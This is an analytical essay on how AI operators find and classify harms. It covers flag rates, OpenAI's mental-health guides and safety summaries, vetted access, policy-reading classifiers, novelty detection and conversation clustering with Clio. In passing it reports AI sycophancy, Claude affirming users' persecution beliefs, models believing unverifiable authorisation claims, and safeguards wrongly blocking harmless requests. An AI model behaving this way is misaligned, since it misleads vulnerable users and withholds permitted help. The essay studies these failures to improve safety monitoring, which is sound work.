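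An operator can also reduce flags by permitting something it used to block. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, though not the development of attacks that exploit them. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards. Part of that drop comes from no longer flagging vulnerability searches, which were correctly flagged under the old rules. Customers may not care whether a flag was correct. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

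### New categories for mental health

The sleepless ChatGPT user who believed he was invincible fell outside OpenAI's self-harm category. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company filled this gap by October 2025 with detailed guides to two more problems: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are fairly common emergencies with intense symptoms. Depression is more common, but the company's work on suicide already covered its most acute form.

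The guides explain how to recognise each problem and what good and bad replies look like. OpenAI used them to train the model and to measure its replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. Those tests had not included either when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

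OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, about twice the share with signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported that replies that did not fully follow its guides had become 65% to 80% less common. The table compares the 0.15% estimate with two other measurements.

| Problem | Fall in poor replies, real traffic | Replies that followed the guides, hard test cases | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians |
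|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | From 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | From 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | From 50% to 97% | 42% |

The first two measurements compare the new model with the previous version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, even though GPT-4o is the weaker model. One likely reason is that an automated grader scored the hard test cases against the same guides that OpenAI used in training. Clinicians may also value things the guides don't cover.

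The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. If they judged independently and were equally accurate, that would mean each was right about 82% to 87% of the time. An automated score of 97% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's guides very closely, but it can't show that 97% of its replies are clinically right.

The estimates from real traffic have a different weakness, because OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations. About one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, only about 8% of the messages it flagged would be real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The estimate also excludes the cases the detector misses. If the detector misses subtle signs of mania and ChatGPT also handles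 them badly, the true improvement is smaller than 65%.

All three measurements are of the model's replies, so they don't show how many people the change helped. But they are good evidence that naming a harm and writing down what a good reply looks like can change a model's behaviour within months. The earlier GPT-5 followed the guides in only 27% of the hard cases of psychosis and mania, and no threshold on a self-harm score would have fixed that.

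### Carrying a warning from one chat to the next

Suppose the man with a grudge against his former colleague writes about it on Monday and asks on Thursday, in a new chat, how to find out when someone leaves work. Assume that one user in 10,000 is planning violence, that the grudge makes this 20 times as likely and that the question makes it 10 times as likely. The risk is then 0.2% based on Monday's chat alone and 0.1% based on Thursday's alone. If the two signals are independent, the risk based on both is about 2%. An operator that acts at 1% would therefore act only if it considered the two chats together.

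In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to connect such chats through "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It can then refuse a detail it would otherwise have given, calm the conversation or suggest help. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should count. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to earlier messages within the same chat.

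| Hard test cases | Improvement in safe replies |
|---|---|
| One long chat, suicide and self-harm | 50% |
| One long chat, harm to others | 16% |
| Several chats, suicide and self-harm | 39% |
| Several chats, harm to others | 52% |

The results for several chats come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI gives no starting rates, but the gains limit how high they could have been. Safe replies in long chats about suicide rose by 50%. If that is a relative increase, at most two-thirds of the earlier replies were safe, and if it means percentage points, at most half were. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so ordinary chats probably went much better.

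The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. An average of 4.34 could mean that many notes contain a small error, or that one in six scored the minimum and the rest were perfect. The second would be much worse for users, because a false note that someone is suicidal or violent can affect later chats about something else. OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. But most everyday users would have no note, so that result is little evidence of how a wrong note affects the person it describes.

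The notes also reduce users' privacy. To write them, a program has to look for signs of suicide or violence in what people tell ChatGPT, and the company then keeps a record of some of the most sensitive things they have said. OpenAI limits the notes to safety facts and keeps them for "a limited time", but does not specify how long. Its announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct a note. The loss of privacy is easier to justify for a risk of suicide than for most other harms, and OpenAI currently restricts the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

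### Finding out who is asking

A virologist and a terrorist can send the same request, and the virologist's earlier chats may look just as alarming. To tell them apart, the operator needs a fact about the person. A statement in the chat is not enough, because a terrorist can also claim to be a virologist. Models sometimes believe such claims, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

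Anthropic instead checks some users before giving them access. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but approved Mythos users get looser safeguards in the fields they work in. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in a separate programme for life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life sciences researchers to apply for access to the current model.

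Suppose 10,000 people want help with virology and ten of them are dangerous. The operator vets them and approves 60% of the honest researchers and 1% of the dangerous people.

| Group | Honest researchers | Dangerous people, on average | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before vetting | 9,990 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Approved | 5,994 | 0.1 | About 1 in 60,000 |
| Not approved | 3,996 | 9.9 | About 1 in 405 |

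Approved users are now one-sixtieth as likely to be dangerous as the original group, so the operator can safely allow them much more. But unapproved users are about two and a half times as likely to be dangerous as the original group. An operator that sets its safeguards by risk should therefore become stricter with unapproved users, including 3,996 honest researchers who have done nothing to deserve it.

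In August 2026, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, apart from the first participants in the life sciences programme. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a virologist in Kenya could not get access, whatever her credentials. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners. Independent researchers and students will probably find approval harder to get than large institutions do, since they have fewer people to vouch for them. If a security team has not applied before an attack, commercial models may block its requests in the middle of the investigation, as happened to Hugging Face's responders.

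Approved users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers. An exemption can also reach people nobody has properly checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use left biology classifiers off for contractors for eleven months, although a later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

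### Classifiers that read the policy

Anthropic needed weeks to rewrite its biology rules and retrain the classifier. A traditional classifier has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so every policy change requires new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two language models that anyone can download and that take the written policy as input along with the content to be classified. The model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and start using it the same day.

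The gpt-oss-safeguard models are a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained that tool by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its verdict matched an expert's. Labeling from a written policy suits new harms, for which few examples exist. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and loosens them as it learns more about the risks. Changing a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers also write their own thresholds into the policy, so they can change a threshold by rewording a sentence.

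OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) measures how well the models apply policies. In the first test in the table, each model received several policies at once and passed an item only if its verdict was right for all of them. The other two tests used one policy or set of rules for more familiar kinds of harmful content and were scored by F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Right on every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat |
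|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The 46.3% score understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because the model has to get every policy right at once. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right about 46% of the time. With five policies, it would need to be right about 86% of the time on each. The same model scored 32.5% without training on policies, so the training clearly helped, but it added only two or three points on the more familiar harms.

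These results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a policy they have not seen, because the report does not state whether the test policies were in their training data. Other researchers' results are mixed. PolicyGuard-4B applied operators' policies well but did badly on agent records, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model missed about half of the harmful items in the test by Faulkner and colleagues. A developer who writes a new category should therefore label a few hundred real examples and check the model's verdicts against them. Reading the model's reasoning cannot replace this check, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

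OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A sensible operator might use gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, while examples of a new harm are scarce, then train a dedicated classifier once it has enough.

The amount of computing that safety reasoning requires also limits what a new rule can do. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning. In fields such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses the two-step screening described earlier, and Safety Reasoner receives only the conversations that small classifiers have selected. If OpenAI added a rule about financial manipulation to Safety Reasoner's policy, the rule would have no effect on conversations the classifiers did not select, and classifiers trained to detect self-harm would be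 unlikely to select one about money. OpenAI would have to train another small classifier, which requires examples, or use more computing to send far more conversations to Safety Reasoner.

### False flags add up

Adding a category also adds false flags. If an operator runs *k* independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of *f*, the share of harmless inputs that at least one of them flags is

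1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Number of detectors | Each wrongly flags 0.5% | Each wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.5% |
| 400 | 87% | 33% |

If their errors are independent, twenty detectors that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless inputs will together flag nearly one in ten. At the same error rate, a system with a separate detector for each of the 400 or so categories in *Poly-Guard* would flag most of its harmless traffic. Real detectors are rarely independent. The total for twenty detectors can range from 0.5%, if they all make their mistakes on the same inputs, to 10%, if their mistakes never overlap. Overlap keeps the total down, but it also means that the same people get flagged for several harms at once.

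The operator can keep the total false positive rate at 0.5% by raising every detector's threshold. With twenty independent detectors, each may then wrongly flag only about 0.025% of harmless inputs. If each harm scores, on average, three standard deviations above harmless traffic on its own detector, a detector catches 66% of its harm at a false positive rate of 0.5% but only 32% at 0.025%. Adding detectors while keeping the total fixed therefore means catching less of every harm already on the list.

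Whether a new category is worth adding depends mostly on how common the harm is. Signs of emotional reliance appear in about 0.03% of messages. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of other messages produces about 19 false flags for each correct one. For a harm that appears in one message in a million, the same detector produces about 5,600. That many false flags may be acceptable if the harm is a biological weapon, but not if it is a rude remark. A new category is also easier to justify when the response is mild, since a user whom ChatGPT wrongly suspects of emotional reliance is barely harmed if it only mentions the value of friends.

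### Somebody has to notice the harm

Users complained when Anthropic's biology safeguards blocked harmless questions, but someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may not think anything is wrong. OpenAI's researchers had to recognise the problem of emotional reliance before the company could write its guide to it.

Larger units and policy-reading classifiers don't remove this limit. A policy-reading model applies only the rules somebody has written. If a fraudster wins a user's trust over several weeks while the user asks ChatGPT for advice about him, the safety summaries will contain nothing about it, because they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

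## How to find what the system has no category for

An operator can look for harms that nobody has defined in two ways. Software can flag inputs that look unlike its training data within milliseconds of their arrival, but an unusual input may be harmless. Staff can look for patterns in complaints, appeals and conversations over weeks or months. These patterns are better evidence of harm, but someone has usually been harmed by the time they appear.

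### Classifiers that can answer "none of these"

Most classifiers have to choose among the classes they know. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, in which new classes turn up in use and the classifier may reject an input as unknown. The paper gives the example of a program that learns to tell dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a boundary between the groups. The program labels everything on one side a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it also labels a raccoon that falls on that side a dog.

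Scheirer and colleagues call the regions far from any training example "open space". The open space risk is the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies in open space. Suppose the dogs in the training data measure between 2 and 4 on a scale that runs to 10, and the classifier calls everything above 2 a dog. Its "dog" region is 8 units long and 6 of them contain no known dogs, so the open space risk is 75%. A second boundary at 5 leaves a region 3 units long with 1 empty unit, and the risk falls to 33%. But a boundary that fits the examples too tightly would reject dogs slightly larger than those in the training data. The classifier therefore minimizes

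open space risk + *λ* × error on the training data,

where *λ* sets how much the known errors count.

A safety system usually has the opposite default and treats an input it has no category for as harmless. If the input resembles none of the examples of harm, no score passes its threshold and the system lets it through.

The paper also measures how "open" a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)).

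A moderation service that is trained on 13 categories, is meant to identify those 13, and meets 400 kinds of harm in use has an openness of 75%. The formula suits experiments better than deployments, because an operator doesn't know how many kinds of harm the service will meet.

### Novelty scores and what deferring costs

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to compute this score. One measures the distance from the model's internal representation of the input to the average of the nearest known class, adjusted for how widely that class spreads in each direction. The other uses the classifier's uncertainty, so an input whose most probable class has a probability of 40% counts as more novel than one whose most probable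 class has a probability of 99%.

When an input's novelty score passes a threshold, the system can abstain. It then withholds its usual decision and sends the input to a larger model, a human reviewer or a cautious default such as a weaker chatbot.

A system that abstains often leaves a lot of work for people. Faulkner and colleagues measured how often guard models would have to abstain, using the second models that ranked the guards' decisions by reliability. To keep errors among the accepted decisions at or below 10%, an operator could accept only 24% to 36% of all decisions, even with the best ranking for each guard. At a million decisions a day, people would have to review at least 639,000. At a minute each, that would take about 1,330 people working eight hours a day. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks than the study's datasets, so the share needing review would probably be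 smaller in practice.

Privacy rules can make abstaining even harder. When the second model received only a scrambled numerical representation of each text, it could accept 14% of one guard's decisions at the 10% limit and less than 2% of the decisions from each of the other two.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

A novelty score answers a different question from a harm score, and the answers can differ in both directions.

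| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A recipe | A written threat, or a stalker's ordinary request for an address |
| Unfamiliar | Slang from a new game | A new type of fraud |

A novelty detector can help with the new fraud. But it will also flag the slang, and it will let the stalker's request through, because thousands of constituents have sent the same request. Harmless people whose dialect is rare in the training data may look novel every day.

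Even a perfect novelty detector can flag mostly harmless conversations. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a thousand involved a new harm and 998,000 were harmless. Suppose 2% of the harmless ones are also new in some way. The detector would then flag about 20,960 conversations, with about 20 false flags for each harmful one. That is still far fewer than the 998 false flags for each extra catch from lowering the threshold on the old score.

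Li and colleagues show that many detectors do not recognise novelty reliably. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether pictures of dogs could be detected by their distance from those classes. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two overlapped.

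Uncertainty has a different flaw, because it can be high for familiar inputs. A classifier can be uncertain about a photo that contains several objects even after processing many such photos. Similarly, a system could receive the question about when a former colleague leaves work a thousand times and still be unable to determine what it means.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in text. A language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another was 96% accurate on familiar data. They set a threshold on the model's uncertainty that let through 95% of the familiar examples. The same threshold let through more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets, where random guessing would have let through 95%. One of these datasets uses different sentences for the same task, so missing the change there may do little damage, but the other is for a different task.

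### A novelty detector has its own threshold

Someone has to decide how unfamiliar an input must be before the system reacts, and that threshold involves the usual trade-off between false alarms and misses. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested several novelty detectors on 1,050 unfamiliar prompts and 954 familiar ones. Raising the threshold generally made the flags more accurate, but the detectors missed more of the unfamiliar prompts.

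In the example of a million conversations, suppose the new harm scores two standard deviations above familiar conversations on a novelty scale. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar conversations catches 37% of the new harm. If no harmless conversations are novel, there are about 27 false flags for each catch. If 2% of harmless conversations are as novel as the new harm, there are about 46.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a detector of this kind for chatbot prompts. They gave it about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections and no harmful ones. Three language models turn each new prompt into embeddings, the detector measures where these embeddings lie relative to those of the nearest safe prompts, and a statistical model of safe prompts turns the measurements into a novelty score. The detector adds at most about 6% to a chatbot's response time.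 The table gives results for two versions. The last column is the share of safe prompts that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of harmful ones.

| Test | AUC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2–3% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% |
| OR-Bench (prompts that provoke needless refusals) | 0.91–0.93 | 22–25% |
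| HarmBench (varied harmful requests) | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% |
| XSTest (alarming words, often used harmlessly) | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% |

If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, about 4.5% of flags would be correct at a 2% false positive rate, and about 0.4% would be correct at a 22% rate.

The percentages may describe the opposite error. All the figures for AdvBench are multiples of 1/520, and AdvBench contains 520 harmful prompts, so the figures could be the share of harmful prompts that the detector missed while letting 95% of safe ones through, unless the team also used 520 safe prompts. The AUC is the same either way, and so is the pattern of excellent results on OffensEval and poor ones on XSTest.

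The choice of safe prompts probably explains part of this pattern. They came from the same collections as the training prompts, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere. A detector can do well on OffensEval just by distinguishing social media posts from chatbot requests, and it might flag a harmless post just as readily. XSTest's short, plain questions look much more like ordinary requests. However, the detector reached an AUC of 0.98 against an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, so it can detect more than a change of format.

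The detector did no better than chance on another dataset, where even the "safe" examples contained a lot of profanity. Before using such a detector, an operator should test it on harmless prompts that are also new, such as those from a new group of customers.

### When more training data cannot help

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines programs that learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. It proves that, under mild conditions, no such program is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as it gets more examples if familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input.

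Suppose half of a chatbot's familiar users ask for a recipe and half ask for someone's address. Stalkers, who are absent from the training data, always ask for an address. A detector that treats address requests as familiar misses every stalker, while one that treats them as new wrongly flags half of the familiar users.

| Share of stalkers in use | Errors if address requests count as familiar | Errors if they count as new |
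|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The better rule changes when stalkers make up a third of users. But the training data contain no stalkers, so they look the same in both rows, and a billion more familiar examples would not show which rule to choose. In practice, the operator knows that stalkers are rare and treats the requests as familiar. This keeps total errors low but misses every stalker.

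A detector can miss a new class even when that class never produces the same input as a familiar one. If the possible inputs are unlimited and the detector can draw only boundaries of limited complexity, the new class can fall in a gap between familiar examples where the detector has not learned to draw a boundary. On a web form with only 200 possible answers, by contrast, a flexible enough detector can learn which answers familiar users give and flag all the others.

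Fang and colleagues proved that when a developer has a fixed number of known data sources, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can come as close as desired to the best result on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The stalker example fails this condition. Images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style can meet it. They conclude that no one should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

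Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard, "non-uniform" learnability, which allows the amount of data a program needs to vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this standard. This is encouraging for detecting harms that differ from familiar traffic, though an operator still has no single number of examples that is always enough. It doesn't help with the stalkers, because an operator can't learn how common they are from any number of familiar examples.

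Adding an "other" class and using a larger model both have limits too. Li and colleagues took a classifier of keyboards and porcupines and added an "other" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier then recognized bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like the known classes. Larger models learn more of the features that distinguish new things from known ones. But on a hard image test, no method based on the features of even the largest model they tried could get the error down to 5%.

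### Finding a pattern over time

People can rarely work out what is wrong from a single strange input. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) extended open-set recognition to a system that also labels the unknowns and adds them as new classes. In a safety system, people do much of the labelling, using evidence from several sources.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
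| User reports | Harm that people notice and blame on the system | Harm that victims welcome, don't recognise or are ashamed of |
| Appeals | Harmless activities that the system blocks | Harm that the system let through |
| Incident databases | Serious harm that other operators have caused | Minor harm, and anything that never became public |
| Expert spot checks | Harm that users accept but a specialist recognises | Rare harm, and harm spread across many accounts |
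| Staged release | Common harm that appears within days | Rare or slow harm, and harm that needs a large number of users |
| Clustering of conversations | Patterns across many users | Single cases, hidden intentions and effects outside the chat |

User reports work least well when people like what is harming them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations it confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them, and in others it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

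Some users later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Ratings collected straight after each reply will miss such regret, but asking users a month later might reveal it. The team mostly measured the potential for harm because it could seldom see what users did afterwards, so the high ratings don't prove that satisfied users were worse off.

Experts can find such cases by reading conversations that nobody has complained about. In the same study, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, an expert who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, and needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If a harm appears in one conversation in 100,000, the expert needs to read about 300,000 for the same chance. Reading more conversations about relationships and lifestyle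 would help, because the rates were much higher there, but an operator would first have to suspect that those topics carry more risk.

In a staged release, the operator gives a new model to a few users before releasing it to everyone else. If a harm affects one user in 5,000 each week, a one-week trial with 10,000 users has an 86% chance of including at least one victim. If it affects one in 100,000, the chance is about 10%. Staff also have to recognise the harm. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o mostly showed that people liked it. A small trial also wouldn't reveal what happens when a whole fleet of robotaxis stops at once.

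### Clustering conversations with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations without choosing the topics in advance. A language model first summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted help with. The tool then uses embeddings of the summaries to group similar ones. Another model gives each group a title and a description, and the tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore. In a test with 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

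Clio can find harm that no single conversation shows. It revealed a large group of conversations, spread over many accounts, with requests to Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were being used together to abuse the service and banned them.

Anthropic also ran Clio after it released, in October 2024, a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Staff knew they could not predict every misuse of a new ability. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, which the rules already prohibited, so the election example is better evidence that Clio finds known violations than that it finds new kinds of harm.

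The tool can also show where existing classifiers fail. A language model rated conversations for concern from 1 to 5, and the team compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The team treated the model's ratings as correct, so this comparison would not reveal a harm that both the model and the classifiers missed.

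Clio's findings also depend on which aspect of a conversation it groups by. Flattery can occur in conversations about business plans, poems and marriages, so grouping by task leaves it scattered across thousands of groups. To find it, an analyst would have to ask about the chatbot's behaviour instead, and would need some idea of what to look for. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used Clio with definitions of the problems they wanted to measure.

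Clio's privacy protection hides rare harms because, in ordinary use, it discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information can leak from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. With that minimum, a harm would have to occur in at least one of every 20,000 conversations to appear in the results from a sample of a million, even if Clio put every case in the same group.

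For safety investigations, Anthropic drops this minimum and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. This finds smaller patterns but protects privacy less. Tamkin and colleagues still warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a harm is absent.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, developed a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new. For incidents, the Good-Turing estimate is

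chance that the next incident is of an unseen type ≈ *n*₁ / *N*,

where *N* is the number of incidents so far and *n*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If an operator has recorded 400 incidents and 12 types have occurred once, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%.

This works because each incident can be compared with the other 399 as if it were the next to occur. For 12 of the 400 incidents, none of the others is of the same type. If the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it should also be of a new type about 3% of the time.

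The estimate is rough when *n*₁ is small. If the average count were 12, a count of 6 or 18 would not be surprising, and the estimate would then be 1.5% or 4.5%. The estimate also depends on how finely staff divide the types. It is 100% if they treat every incident as its own type, and zero if they put everything under "harm". The 3% is a share of incidents, so it doesn't measure how many types remain unseen or how severe they are.

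The assumption that new incidents come from the same source as old ones is often wrong. A new model can fail in ways the old one never did, so 400 incidents from its predecessor are weak evidence of how it will fail. The estimate is also too low if people start using the same model for something else, as when ChatGPT's users began asking more often for personal advice. One news story can produce 200 reports of the same problem. If those reports made up half of the 400 incidents, counting them as a single incident would raise the estimate from 3% to about 6%.

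Unreported harm is the most serious problem, because the formula applies only to the next reported incident. Suppose a fifth of all harm belongs to types that nobody reports. The chance that the next harm is of an unseen type is then 20% plus 3% of the remaining 80%, or about 22%, but an operator with a perfect record of complaints would still calculate 3%.

Comparing two sources gives another estimate. Suppose user reports reveal 20 types of harm and expert checks also reveal 20, with 10 types on both lists. The user reports include half of the types that the experts found. If they also include half of all types, there are about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 30, so about 10 remain unseen. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the sources are independent and that no type is much harder to find than the others. A harm that victims enjoy and experts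 don't recognise would be on neither list, and the estimate would again be too low.

### Does somebody have to be harmed first?

The moral problem with learning from incidents is that the first victims of a new harm suffer it before anyone else is protected. Some of this harm is avoidable because people can foresee it. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the faulty GPT-4o update, and people could have predicted that a stopped robotaxi might block a fire engine. Hazard analysis before release, which ISO 21448 requires for vehicles, can find such harms if analysts consider what happens when the system works exactly as designed. Incident databases also let an operator learn from harm that has happened elsewhere. Neither method will find a harm that arises from a use nobody has imagined.

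Small releases limit the damage but do not eliminate it. Suppose one victim in ten reports a new harm, and staff recognise the pattern after three reports. On average, about 30 people are harmed before staff recognise it, whatever the size of the release. A larger release then leads to more further victims while staff investigate. If one user in 5,000 is harmed each week, a release to 100,000 people harms 20 a week, and a release to 100 million harms 20,000.

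A very small release can also end before staff see the pattern. With 10,000 users, the same harm affects two people a week, so three reports would take about 15 weeks to arrive. In a release of any size, staff would recognise the harm after about six victims if half of them reported it instead of a tenth. An operator can get closer to that rate by asking users later how a conversation affected them and by having experts read a random sample of conversations, starting on the first day.

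Some harms are too serious to learn from after even one person is hurt, and a biological weapon could kill thousands. If a company blocks a whole subject at first, as Anthropic did with biology in Fable 5, it can learn from the complaints of wrongly blocked users instead of from an attack. But it can do this only for subjects that someone has already recognised as dangerous.
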